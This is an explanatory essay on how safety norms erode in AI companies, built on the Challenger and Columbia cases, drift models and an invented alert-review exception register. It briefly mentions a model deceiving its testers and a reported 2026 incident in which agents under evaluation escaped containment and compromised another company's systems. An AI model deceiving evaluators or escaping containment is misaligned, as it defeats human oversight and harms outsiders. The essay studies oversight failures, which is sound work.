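# Detecting the gradual erosion of safety norms in AI companies

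## What erosion of safety norms means in an AI company

A safety norm is a practice, written or unwritten, that an organisation expects its people to follow to prevent harm. Norms can weaken without anybody deciding to drop them. A team skips a step once, for a good reason, and nothing bad happens. The next team treats this as a precedent, and some years later the step is still in the written procedure, but hardly anyone follows it. Erosion is a lasting loosening of a norm in practice, whether or not the written rule has changed. Companies that build advanced AI also depend on safety norms, such as finishing certain tests before releasing a model. But most of what researchers know about erosion comes from older industries, and much of the vocabulary comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of a single shuttle launch.

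### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986, NASA launched the shuttle Challenger on a cold Florida morning. It broke apart 73 seconds later, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters. Each booster had four segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings, a little over a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each joint between them.

The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. At liftoff the air was 36°F (2°C), 15 degrees Fahrenheit colder than at any earlier launch. The presidential commission that investigated found that heat had damaged the O-rings on four of the 21 launches at 61°F or warmer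 and on every launch below 61°F, according to findings printed in the Los Angeles Times (1986). But the commission also found, as Vaughan reports in *System Effects*, that managers and engineers had never analysed the flight history carefully enough to weigh the risk properly that night.

The space shuttle's designers had predicted no O-ring damage, so the first eroded ring was a departure from the specification. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after NASA lost a second shuttle, describes what followed. Engineers analysed the damage and concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and NASA flew again without losing the shuttle. Engineers then had a figure for tolerable erosion, and they counted new damage within that figure as the joint behaving as predicted. When a flight returned with worse damage, they took the safe return as evidence of a safety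 margin and added the damage to their experience base, which the board likens to an elastic waistband.

A flight in January 1985 might have broken the pattern. The shuttle had stood on the pad through three nights of unprecedented cold, and afterwards engineers found that gas had eroded the primary O-ring and reached the secondary one, blackening the putty between them. The joint had nearly failed, but the engineers reasoned that the erosion was within earlier experience, that the secondary ring was intact, and that Florida was unlikely to get so cold again. They therefore put off testing the effect of cold, and a year later nobody had done the tests. NASA had also lowered the joint's rating from Criticality 1, a ranking based on the consequences of failure, to 1-R, where the R stood for "redundant". In the month before the Challenger launch, it closed the problem out of its reporting system.

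Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from a safety norm as normal because nothing bad has followed. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) sums up how NASA first accepted one anomaly and then more and more, until flying with damaged O-rings was routine.

### Mistake or misconduct

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traced the disaster to a badly designed joint and to managers at NASA and Thiokol who first missed the flaw, then left it unrepaired, and finally decided they could fly with it. Much of the press took this to mean that managers had knowingly taken a risk to keep to a schedule. Vaughan believed this too, and chose the case because she wanted an example of organisational misconduct. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she found that it wasn't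 one. In the thirteenth month of the project, she checked the three most controversial alleged rule violations against NASA's own procedures and found that the rules prescribed all three actions.

Some alarming words in the Challenger records were terms from NASA's safety procedures. A "launch constraint" triggered an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record that the review had taken place and that an exception was justified. NASA put a launch constraint on the boosters after extensive O-ring damage on a 1985 mission, and the booster project manager then waived it before every remaining flight until Challenger. Members of the commission heard "waive" as "ignore". The phrase "acceptable risk" on the booster charts showed that engineers had gone through a procedure too. Vaughan found the same phrase on charts for other shuttle parts, and later found an explanation in a NASA document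 from before the first flight. The shuttle was experimental and some risk would always remain, so engineers had to judge before each launch whether they could accept it. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, was astonished to find the phrase on the booster charts and compared the launches to Russian roulette. Even "catastrophe", in a 1985 memo by the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly, was the name of an official failure category that covered more than 700 parts.

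She also found that the managers and engineers had agreed that the earlier damage was acceptable. The engineers who opposed the launch had themselves called it acceptable in charts they drew up. This did not come out in the public hearings because, of the 15 working engineers who took part in the teleconference, the commission called only the seven who had argued against launching.

Vaughan concluded that the Challenger accident came from conformity, because people followed rules that led to a bad outcome. When she sent her draft to those involved, Boisjoly objected, "You make us sound like puppets." His objection has merit, because even after calling the risk acceptable, NASA could have stopped flying a joint it knew was flawed until it had a better one. The Columbia board also noted that some engineers dissented in the last months before Challenger, and it insisted that individuals remain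 responsible for what they do. The board agreed with Vaughan on most other points, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because she worked on its staff and wrote a chapter of its report. Her documents strongly support her account of the years of small decisions, which matter more for detecting erosion. Her account of the final night, when engineers said no and managers overrode them, relies more on interpretation.

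### Why nobody stopped it

Production pressure is pressure from schedules, costs or competitors to finish work sooner or with fewer resources. At NASA, Congress and the White House had cut the shuttle's budget and made efficiency the measure of success, and engineers saw colleagues working nights and weekends. The pressure rarely took the form of an order. One booster manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings, because a booster with a failed parachute sank and cost money, while eroded O-rings had no serious economic consequences. Yet NASA often delayed launches. It postponed Challenger's launch three times, and the engineers who opposed that launch had earlier brought about a two-month delay over another matter. NASA stopped flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but production pressure affected how it handled ambiguous problems that the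 shuttle seemed to be tolerating.

Vaughan attributes the reviewers' failure to step in to structural secrecy, her term for the way division of labour and hierarchy keep safety information from those who decide, without anyone hiding it. Before each launch, a Flight Readiness Review passed the engineers' risk assessments up through four levels. Thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level shrank to two pages and ten minutes at the top, and the contradictory data dropped out on the way. NASA's outside safety panel visited infrequently and heard of a problem only if the engineers had already classed it as serious. The Rogers Commission found that those who made the launch decision did not know the recent O-ring history at all. Vaughan disputes this for the agency as a whole, arguing that people knew about the damage but that a sense of how serious it was did not spread.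 In its chapter on safety staff, the commission also records its surprise that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

This doesn't mean that people at NASA were careless. A photograph from 1985 shows technicians in surgical scrubs fitting an O-ring into its groove. Safety culture means the shared assumptions and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives safety in its decisions. One such assumption at NASA was that people who had followed every procedure had done everything possible. Safety climate is a narrower term for what staff say, at one moment, about how much safety counts at work, which researchers measure by questionnaire. The two can differ. Before 1986, a questionnaire at NASA might well have produced reassuring results, since most of the people filling it in believed that the boosters were safe enough to fly.

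### Mixed, weak and routine signals

Vaughan asked how the O-ring damage, which in hindsight looks like a series of warnings, appeared to people who saw it one flight at a time. She describes three ways a warning can mislead.

A mixed signal is a warning followed by an all-clear. A flight came back with damage, engineers made a fix, and the next few flights had no damage, so the fix appeared to have worked. An AI company would get a mixed signal if a model deceived its testers, the developers retrained it, and the next rounds of testing found no deception. The retraining may have removed the behaviour, or the tests may have stopped detecting it.

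A weak signal comes from circumstances that look too odd to recur. The clearest example is the cold launch of January 1985, which also shows that analysis can weaken a signal that began strong. The engineers investigated a near-failure and, through a series of reasonable steps, persuaded themselves not to worry about it. AI developers could do the same with an alarming test result that they trace to an unusual configuration.

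A routine signal occurs so often that people stop treating it as a warning. Once O-ring erosion in the space shuttle's booster joints became frequent, people took it as a sign that the joints were behaving as usual. Any monitoring tool that raises the same alert every day risks the same effect, even when the alert is correct.

These interpretations were sensible given the evidence from a single flight. But NASA examined the incidents separately, and the trend is visible mostly when they are compared.

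### Which norms an AI company could lose

The table lists norms that matter in a company developing advanced AI, with example signs of their erosion. The table is generic, and including a sign does not mean that any particular company shows it.

| Safety norm | What it guards against | What erosion could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the required tests before release | Releasing a model with a dangerous ability that nobody has measured | Some tests end after release; short versions replace full ones |
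| Monitor the models that staff use internally | A model causing harm inside the company before any customer sees it | Use grows faster than monitoring; alerts pile up unread |
| Isolate test environments | A model under test reaching real systems | Network access granted for one experiment stays on |
| Follow security rules | Theft of a model, or misuse by an insider | Temporary access rights never lapse |
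| Review changes to code and training | Faults or unwanted behaviour slipping in | Reviewers approve large changes within minutes |
| Answer safety objections in writing | A concern vanishing after a meeting | Replies arrive after the decision, then stop arriving |

Isolation has already failed at least once. In July 2026, agents under evaluation escaped containment and compromised another company's production systems, according to an OpenAI report cited in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The incident shows why the norm of isolation exists, but one incident can't establish whether the norm had been eroding beforehand. The same paper recommends that companies document each objection, answer it in writing and escalate it outside the management chain that is under pressure to ship. This norm can erode only in a company that has already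 adopted it.

### Telling erosion apart from its neighbours

Safety norms can erode whether or not practice departs from the written rules. At NASA, the two stayed close to the end. Every waiver was signed, but the amount of damage a waiver could cover grew. At Three Mile Island, the US nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, operators had got used to handling routine anomalies through informal workarounds. By the time of the accident, according to Barkett and colleagues, their practice differed greatly from the formal procedures. An auditor could have caught this drift by comparing the rulebook with the work, but would have found the paperwork in order at NASA. Detecting the drift there requires a baseline, meaning a dated standard or past level of practice to compare with the present.

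Erosion differs from both a single exception and a broken rule. Suppose a company requires ten tests to finish before any release. A manager approves a release with nine finished, and the tenth finds no problems a week later. If the next release waits for all ten, this was a single exception and nothing has eroded. Suppose instead that the next release goes out with eight finished and the one after that with six, and each approval cites the previous one. The norm of finishing all ten tests is then gone, even though no manager broke a rule, because each had the authority to approve an exception.

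The company might also announce that six tests are now enough and give its reasons. An open policy change may be unwise, but it has a date and somebody who answers for it, and people can dispute it. Open change can be hard to distinguish from erosion, though. A rewritten policy may merely record a loosening that had already happened in practice, and several small rewrites can add up to a change that nobody would have approved in a single step.

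It would be misconduct if a manager knew that the rule allowed no exception, released the model anyway and reported ten finished tests. Vaughan's original test for misconduct was whether somebody had violated a rule, and in the case she studied nobody had. An investigator looking for culprits searches for broken rules and concealment, and would find neither in a case of pure erosion. Vaughan does think the two are related, because an organisation that has got used to small departures makes it easier for ordinary people to slide into real wrongdoing without noticing.

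### How AI companies differ from NASA

NASA had mature procedures when its safety norms drifted. The leading AI companies are, by Barkett and colleagues' count, not much more than a decade old. Their paper argues that four mechanisms of drift are all at work in these companies, and that the companies' youth is part of the problem. Older industries built up their norms over decades, often after accidents. Without such norms, whatever the industry currently does becomes the standard, and a practice that would have looked deviant under an older rule looks normal.

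AI companies also write most of their own safety rules. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which AI capabilities call for which tests and safeguards. The company usually also runs the tests and decides whether it has complied with the framework. NASA had part of this problem, because its internal safety office depended on the agency for money and authority. But NASA also answered to Congress and to an outside panel, though the panel rarely visited.

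Warning signs are also harder to measure in AI. Engineers could inspect an O-ring after a flight and see how far the gas had eaten into it. Nobody can remove a comparable part from a language model, and it is often unclear whether an odd output is an anomaly at all. This also makes a safety culture harder to build. Pilots and nurses broadly agree on what an accident looks like, and they or people near them suffer when one happens. In AI, people disagree about the main risks, and the worst ones are rare or have not yet happened, and would mostly harm outsiders. Checklists and drills keep safety in mind in other fields, but they suit familiar hazards. A company without a safety culture can still hold audits and publish standards, but its staff will tend to treat them as formalities.

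Barkett and colleagues concede, in the companies' favour, that people in AI discuss these dangers far more than people at NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. They also concede that their evidence, which includes resignations by safety researchers and revisions of published policies, is as consistent with learning as with drift. A company that shortens a test after a quiet year may have found that the test wasn't useful, or it may be treating the lack of an accident as evidence of safety, as NASA did when shuttles returned safely with damaged O-rings.

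## How schedule pressure and ambiguity shift a norm

### Drift towards a limit nobody can see

People usually have some freedom in how they do their work, and they use it to save effort, while their managers push for lower costs. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, uses these two pressures to explain accidents. It describes daily practice as a point moving in a space with three limits, beyond which the company goes broke, the workload becomes unbearable, or the work becomes unsafe. People constantly try small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the jostling of gas molecules. These would cancel out if nothing favoured one direction, but managers steer away from the financial limit and staff steer away from overwork, so practice drifts towards the safety limit.

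Managers and staff notice early when they reach the limits on budget and workload. Overspending shows up in the monthly accounts, and engineers feel overwork the same day. The safety limit is much harder to notice, partly because well-designed systems have several layers of defence. If one crew skips a check, the other checks still hold and nothing happens. Rasmussen concluded that layered defences tend to decay over time when cost pressure dominates. A team's remaining safety margin also depends on how far other teams have already relaxed their checks, which it usually can't see.

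One of Rasmussen's examples is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a British ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. His diagram of the accident includes extra equipment aboard, excess passengers, overloaded lorries, time pressure from operations managers and a changed docking procedure. People in different offices made these choices, and nobody saw them together. Rasmussen argued that once such choices have accumulated, a normal variation in somebody's behaviour can set off the accident, and that if that person had done better, something else would probably have set it off later. This is hard to test because he drew the pattern from court reports on disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, which leave out companies that drifted and then corrected themselves.

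The model also suggests that wider safety margins and safety campaigns will disappoint. People tend to adapt to a wider margin and use up the extra room. Campaigns push practice back from the limit, but only for as long as somebody keeps running them. Rasmussen preferred to make the limit visible and let people practise working near it. AI companies would find this difficult, since nobody knows how many days of testing it takes to find a dangerous ability in a new AI model.

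### Practical drift

Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, studied how such drift can stay harmless for years and then kill people within minutes. His book *Friendly Fire* (2000) is about two American fighter jets patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq that shot down two US Army helicopters on 14 April 1994, killing all 26 people aboard. The helicopter crews were using a different radio frequency from the fighters and an identification code meant for flights outside the zone. Neither had caused trouble on earlier flights.

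Snook called the process practical drift, meaning that local practice gradually departs from written procedure. Planners write strict rules with the worst case in mind. On ordinary days the rules look excessive, so each unit adapts them to its own work. This does little harm while the units rarely depend on each other, but when they do, each unit acts as if the others were still following the original rules.

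Something similar could happen between two teams in an AI company. The testing team might shorten a test because it relies on monitoring to catch problems after release, while the monitoring team has turned off some noisy alerts because it relies on the test. Each decision would be reasonable if the other team were still following the rulebook.

### Standards that fall and stay down

Rasmussen and Snook describe drift without measuring it. Oliva and Sterman (2001), in *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, built a mathematical model of it and fitted the model to a lending centre at a large British bank, using the bank's records, interviews and observation. When loan applications outran the staff, employees could work longer hours or spend less time on each application. The model follows the time they actually spend on an order, T, and the time they think an order deserves, T*:

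dT*/dt = (T − T*) / τ

The standard moves towards current practice over an adjustment time, τ. Oliva and Sterman let τ differ depending on whether practice was below or above the standard. In the fitted model, the standard fell to match hurried work but hardly rose again when the hurry ended, so a temporary staff shortage caused a lasting loss of quality.

The model also shows why managers might not notice. In simplified form, work pressure is the work waiting to be done, counted at the standard time per order, divided by the capacity of the staff:

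pressure = (orders × T*) / capacity

When the standard, T*, falls, the pressure falls too, even if the bank has hired nobody and has just as many applications. Managers who plan staffing from the standard then see no shortage, so they budget for the lower standard.

This evidence comes from one bank office that handled loans, so the same asymmetry may not hold for safety tests. For instance, an AI company might quickly restore a long test after a bad scare. But the bank's customers could complain about poor service, an advantage a safety team lacks because a skipped test produces no complaints.

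### A worked example

Suppose an AI company's staff accept that a new model needs 20 days of safety testing. Call the accepted time S and the days actually spent D. After each release, S moves part of the way towards D:

new S = S + a × (D − S)

Let a be 0.4 when D is below S, and 0.05 when D is above it. These numbers are invented, and only the asymmetry comes from the bank study. If every hurried release gets 80% of the accepted time, S falls by 0.4 × 20%, or 8%, with each one.

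| Hurried release | Accepted time before it | Days spent | Shortfall against accepted time | Shortfall against the original 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20.0 | 16.0 | 20% | 20% |
| 2nd | 18.4 | 14.7 | 20% | 26% |
| 5th | 14.3 | 11.5 | 20% | 43% |
| 10th | 9.4 | 7.6 | 20% | 62% |

After the tenth release, the accepted testing time is 8.7 days, less than half the original, though nobody proposed a cut that large. A manager who compares each release with current expectations sees the same modest shortfall every time, and would see the full decline only by comparing against the original baseline.

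If the pressure then ends and the next ten releases get 20 days each, S climbs back only to 13.2 days. Reaching 18 would take 34 such releases. This estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the company spends 20 days on testing when its staff consider about nine sufficient. If releases without schedule pressure get only the accepted time, D equals S and S does not recover.

This result depends heavily on S falling more readily than it rises. If hurried releases alternated with full 20-day ones, the accepted time would eventually settle at just under 8 days. If S rose as readily as it fell, with a at 0.4 in both directions, the same alternation would leave it at about 18 days. So whether occasional hurry does lasting damage depends on how well standards recover afterwards, which a company could check in its own records.

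### What ambiguity adds

Schedule pressure gives people a reason to loosen a norm, and ambiguity lets them do it without feeling that they have. Suppose a safety framework requires stronger safeguards once a model gives "meaningful help" with making a weapon, and in a trial the model helps beginners through three steps out of ten. Two honest experts could disagree about whether this is meaningful. The release can go ahead tomorrow if they call it a pass, but slips by weeks otherwise. The deadline makes a pass more attractive, and people can choose it without being dishonest. Three steps out of ten then becomes a known pass, so reviewers of the next model only start to argue at four.

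Boeing's 737 MAX is a real example of such steps. Barkett and colleagues describe how MCAS, the software that pushed the aircraft's nose down in two fatal crashes, began as a minor system for rare, steep nose-up flight. During development, Boeing gave it more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, and each change was assessed as acceptable.

Ambiguity also makes the burden of proof matter a great deal. At NASA, engineers once had to show that a flight was safe, but by the eve of the Challenger launch, those urging caution had to show that it was unsafe. When the evidence is unclear, neither side can prove its case, so the side with the burden of proof loses. Barkett and colleagues point out that a staged release can reverse the burden in the same way. If a model advances to the next stage unless somebody produces evidence of failure, a shortage of evidence speeds up its release.

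Retesting can also bias the outcome if staff rerun fails but never passes. Suppose a model is dangerous, and a test detects this 80% of the time. With one run, the model has a 20% chance of passing. If staff rerun a failed test up to twice and accept the first pass, that chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, assuming the runs are independent. Each rerun is easy to defend, because tests do go wrong.

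### Four mechanisms and the evidence from AI companies

Barkett and colleagues name four mechanisms behind this kind of drift. Two of them, production pressure and structural secrecy, come from Vaughan's account of NASA. The others are false assurance from prior success, where people take the absence of disaster as evidence of safety, and the erosion of independent oversight, where regulators and the companies they watch grow too close. The paper cites a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But the review collected studies that had applied the idea of normalised deviance, so the finding is unsurprising and can't show how often companies under pressure drift.

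Production pressure has the most evidence in AI, though the older evidence is press reporting about one company. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week, and that staff had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week with OpenAI's o3 model. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers had six months with that model, and that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient.

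These figures change in the direction expected from the worked example, but they don't form a series. Most come from unnamed people, they cover different kinds of tester, and they measure days rather than work done. A week of automated tests might cover more than a month of manual ones, but it might also miss the kind of ability that took two months to find in GPT-4.

In a July 2026 memo, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote that the company was training models much faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly", according to Gizmodo. He added that this made safety harder to coordinate. The Chinese technology writer 苗 (2026) concludes in *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* that shorter cycles have left less time for safety review. That is plausible but inferred, since the quoted part of the memo gives no figure for testing time. 苗 also describes an economic model from the University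 of Chicago in which each company divides its resources between speed and safety. When total resources are fixed, companies put more into speed as the number of competitors grows. Past a certain number of competitors, they race even when they expect to lose by it on average. The model produces this pressure without assuming bad managers, but it shows what would follow from its assumptions, not what happened inside a company.

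Commercial pressure doesn't always win. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* that OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra around the start of October 2026 after the model failed the company's own safety tests. But NASA also stopped flights when the danger was clear. The harder test is what a company does with a result that two competent people read differently, and outsiders rarely hear about such results.

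Barkett and colleagues also claim that the burden of proof in AI has already moved to those who urge caution. The works they cite include Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and a 2016 mathematical model of an AI race. Both are too old to show how today's companies decide on a release. The claim may well be true, but minutes of release meetings would be better evidence for it.

The paper's evidence for false assurance is the way companies use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. When a model passes and nothing bad happens after release, people gain confidence in both the model and the test. The paper also cites a 2024 study which found that scores on many safety benchmarks mostly reflect a model's general capability, so a better score may look like progress in safety when the model has only become more capable. This makes false assurance likely, but Barkett and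 colleagues don't cite a release decision in which managers used a record without incidents as a reason to test less.

Their evidence for structural secrecy is weaker. They point to safety researchers who left and said publicly that products had come first. One was Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. He resigned in May 2024 and accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). That complaint is about priorities rather than structural secrecy, because somebody who argued with the leadership and lost did get the information to the people who decide.

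The 737 MAX is the paper's main example of weakened oversight. Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee, and managers at the regulator overruled their own engineers. AI companies likewise judge their own compliance. But "erosion" is an odd word for this, because AI companies never had an outside check to wear away. The word better fits changes inside a company. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* counts three safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved, and its *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes how OpenAI's safety teams came to report to a vice-president who also runs research.

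Chen's reason for the merger, as 苗 quotes it, was to bring safety into decisions about models, products and releases "earlier and more directly". If the merger works, safety information will reach decision-makers sooner, which will reduce structural secrecy. But the people who raise objections now answer to somebody with research targets to meet. A company can improve on one mechanism while getting worse on another, so counting the mechanisms present is a poor way to judge whether its norms are slipping.

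### The dispute over iterative deployment

AI companies have a principled argument for releasing models often. In what they call iterative deployment, they release a model, watch how people use it, and apply the lessons to the next one. Chen has said that combining research with real-world use speeds up feedback and learning, according to TechBriefly (2026). If this is right, a shorter test before release may be reasonable, because the company learns more afterwards.

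David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports on 12 launches, criticized this way of working when he left in October 2026. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he wrote in The Atlantic that the company "has thrived by trial and error", but that the stakes of the inevitable failures now grow with the technology. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring, which doesn't answer his complaint about pace.

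The argument continued online, and the newsletter thezvi reproduces much of it. Miles Brundage, who once worked on policy at OpenAI, said he regretted having helped to spread the idea of iterative deployment. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon disagreed and called it a massive success. roon argued that if models have become too dangerous to scale much further, the industry will have learned this through iterative deployment. Brundage then narrowed his objection to shipping products with known flaws when this speeds up shipping but not learning. He accepted learning from experience when there was no other way to learn, but thought the term had given people licence to be sloppy. Joshua Achiam, who had spent nine years on safety research at OpenAI, accepted the core of Robinson's critique and said that practices that had worked a year earlier were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents.

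Under roon's defence, no outcome could count against the method, because a quiet release shows that it works and a dangerous one shows that it has taught people something. The failure that Robinson cited happened during testing, so it is poor evidence that releasing products was necessary to learn the lesson. Still, roon has a point that people who never release anything will be wrong about some dangers and have no way of finding out.

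Brundage's narrower objection is more useful because someone could check it. Before each launch, a company could list the flaws it already knows about and what it expects to learn from releasing anyway. A few months later, it could compare the list with what it learned. If the same flaws keep coming back and the company has learned nothing, it is releasing under production pressure and calling that iterative deployment.

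Adding layers of redundancy, as Robinson proposes, would help, but Rasmussen warned that layers also hide decay. A company that added them would need to test each one separately.

### When bending a rule is good practice

Rasmussen argued that people practically never follow written instructions to the letter, and that work would suffer if they did. Civil servants, for example, can go on strike by following every rule. Whoever writes an instruction usually considers only one task, while the person doing it has several under way and knows about local conditions the writer couldn't foresee. Even in nuclear control rooms, researchers repeatedly found operators modifying their instructions, often sensibly given their workload. After an accident, an investigator can nearly always find somebody who broke a rule, because people also break rules when nothing goes wrong.

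Researchers in resilience engineering, a school of safety research associated with Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, argue that the same everyday adjustments produce both success and failure, and that success is far more common. A company that eliminated every deviation would lose many of the adjustments that keep it running. On this view, "drift" is often a label people apply after an accident to behaviour they would otherwise have called skill.

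This is a serious problem for monitoring schemes that count departures from the rulebook, but less of a problem for those based on what each step was for. An engineer who replaces a slow manual test with an automated one that finds the same faults has dropped the written rule but kept its protection. In a healthy adaptation like this, the engineer can tell an investigator what now does the job of the old step.

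Adaptation also works best where people soon learn the results. An operator who handles a valve differently can see within minutes whether the pressure holds, but an evaluator who drops a test for a rare danger may never find out what it would have caught. Even a hundred uneventful releases are weak evidence about an event expected once in a thousand. So the case for trusting people's adjustments is good for most of the work in an AI company, but weakest for tests of rare and severe harms.

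### The traces that erosion should leave

People can notice that practice has moved away from its baseline without knowing where the safety limit is. The table shows how each kind of evidence might look if a norm had eroded, and how it might look if the company had instead learned that it could safely do less.

| Evidence | If the norm eroded | If the company learned |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on tests | Falls near deadlines and stays low afterwards | Falls after somebody checks what the dropped days used to find |
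| Exceptions | Cite earlier exceptions and grow | Cite new evidence and expire |
| Disputed results | Nearly always end as passes; staff rerun only the fails | Sometimes cause delay; staff rerun some passes too |
| Approval documents | Shift from evidence of safety to a lack of evidence of danger | Still require evidence of safety |
| Staffing plans | Assume the shorter test without comment | Record the change and the reason for it |
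| Newer staff | Believe that the short test is the full one | Know that it was once longer, and why it changed |

One row on its own is weak evidence, and a single rushed quarter can produce several of the signs in the middle column. Calm periods are therefore more informative than busy ones. For example, when a launch slips for a reason unrelated to safety, the testers gain extra days. If they use them to run tests they had cut, they still hold the old standard, but if nobody thinks there is anything left to test, the shorter testing time has become the norm.

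## Recording exceptions and learning from incidents

An exception register is a dated list of every departure from a safety norm, approved or not. People can usually defend a single exception, and a tenth in a row is harder to defend only if someone has recorded the other nine. A company can start a register in a spreadsheet.

Aviation has worked this way for decades. Airliners often fly with something broken, and before departure the crew checks the fault against a minimum equipment list of what may be out of order and under what conditions. Under US rules, the airline must repair most faults on the list within three, ten or 120 days, depending on the category. In *What Happens to the No?*, the technology blogger Arvidsson (2026) recommends the list as a model for offices because it makes people state conditions, name an owner and set a real expiry date. He writes that most organisations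 have a process on paper for accepting risks, but in practice rely on hallway conversations and comment threads that disappear when the project ends.

### Keeping an exception register

The procedure has four steps.

1. List the safety norms, including the unwritten ones, with the date the company adopted each and what people actually did at the time. This is the baseline.
2. Log each departure on the day it happens, with the reason, the approver, an expiry date and a compensating measure, meaning something that makes up for part of the lost protection.
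3. When an exception expires, record whether people went back to the norm, renewed the exception or changed the rule.
4. Every few months, have somebody from outside the teams concerned read the whole list from the beginning.

That reader looks for exceptions that people keep renewing, recurring reasons, approvals by a team facing its own deadline, and exceptions that become rule changes. The register below is invented and covers one norm, adopted on 1 March, which requires a person to read every alert about the company's internal AI agents within 24 hours.

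| No. | Date | Departure | Reason | Approver | Compensating measure | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 March | Read alerts within 48 hours | Two reviewers are ill | Head of monitoring | Severe alerts still read the same day | 11 March |
| 2 | 11 March | Renew no. 1 | Backlog from the illness | Head of monitoring | As before | 31 March |
| 3 | 29 April | Read only a sample of the coding agent's alerts | Launch in two weeks; most alerts are false | Launch lead | 50 random alerts read each week | 14 May |
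| 4 | 14 May | Renew no. 3 | The samples contained nothing serious | Launch lead | As before | 30 June |
| 5 | 30 June | Sample the alerts of all agents | Same treatment for every agent | Head of product | As before | 30 September |
| 6 | 30 September | Change the rule to a weekly sample | Matches current practice | Policy team | None | Never |

Each line is reasonable, but in seven months the company went from reading every alert within a day to reading 50 a week, a change nobody would have proposed in March. Only the second of the five exceptions ended with a return to the norm. The launch lead approved two of the others while preparing a launch that they made easier.

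The compensating measure also became weaker without anybody changing it. Suppose the coding agent produces 500 alerts a week, of which five are serious. A random sample of 50 has about a 41% chance of including at least one serious alert. Two weekly samples would both contain no serious alerts about 35% of the time, so the clean result behind the fourth entry was weak evidence. If all the agents produce 5,000 alerts a week, of which five are serious, the chance that a sample of 50 includes one falls to about 5%.

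A company that was learning might have made the same first three entries, but before renewing the third, it would have had people read every alert for a week to find out what the samples missed. If the register had hundreds of entries, the company could also set statistical alarms on the patterns, but in a register this short, a careful reader can spot them.

Managers shouldn't set targets for the number of exceptions, since the easiest way to meet such a target is to stop logging exceptions. The share of exceptions that end with a return to the norm is more informative, because logging an ordinary, temporary departure raises that share.

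### NASA's waivers

NASA kept a register like this for the space shuttle. By 2003, it was tracking 5,396 hazards on its Critical Items List, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. It classed 4,222 of them as failures that would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of those, about three in four, had waivers. More than 36% of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

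NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a critical part, and a spacecraft has many such parts, so the number of waivers doesn't prove carelessness. The missing reviews are more serious, because for over a thousand waivers nobody had checked in a decade whether the reasons for granting them still held.

NASA had been warned about this in 1988, when a committee reviewing its risk management after Challenger found few consistent criteria for approving or rejecting waivers. The written justifications seemed biased towards proving the design safe, and some ignored significant evidence against it. The board's investigators later found hazard reports that accepted a risk "based on experience from previous flights". They also found that only the most expert users could make effective use of the waiver section in NASA's problem database, and even a complete register won't reveal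 a pattern if few people can search it.

### The foam that destroyed Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. A piece of insulating foam broke away from its external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and struck the left wing, according to the accident investigation board's summary as printed by Spaceflight Now. The foam made a hole in the wing's heat protection. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, superheated air got into the wing and destroyed it, and all seven people aboard died.

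The shuttle's specifications allowed no such debris, but Columbia needed more than 300 new tiles after its first flight in 1981. Engineers said they would have struggled to clear it for launch had they known about the debris in advance. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam came loose on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images. Shuttles returned with an average of 143 dents in their tiles, and over the years NASA came to treat the dents as something to repair between flights.

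The most dangerous pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge shaped by hand near the front attachment between shuttle and tank. The board found seven losses there among the 72 flights with good enough pictures. A list of those losses by date is the register that NASA could have had.

| Launch | Foam missing from the ramp | What NASA did with it |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Declared an anomaly, then closed it after repairing the shuttle's tiles |
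| January 1990 | Part of a gap up to 28 inches wide | Declared an anomaly, then closed it with a theory about trapped gas |
| June 1992 | About 26 by 10 inches | One office closed it as an accepted risk, another as no safety issue |
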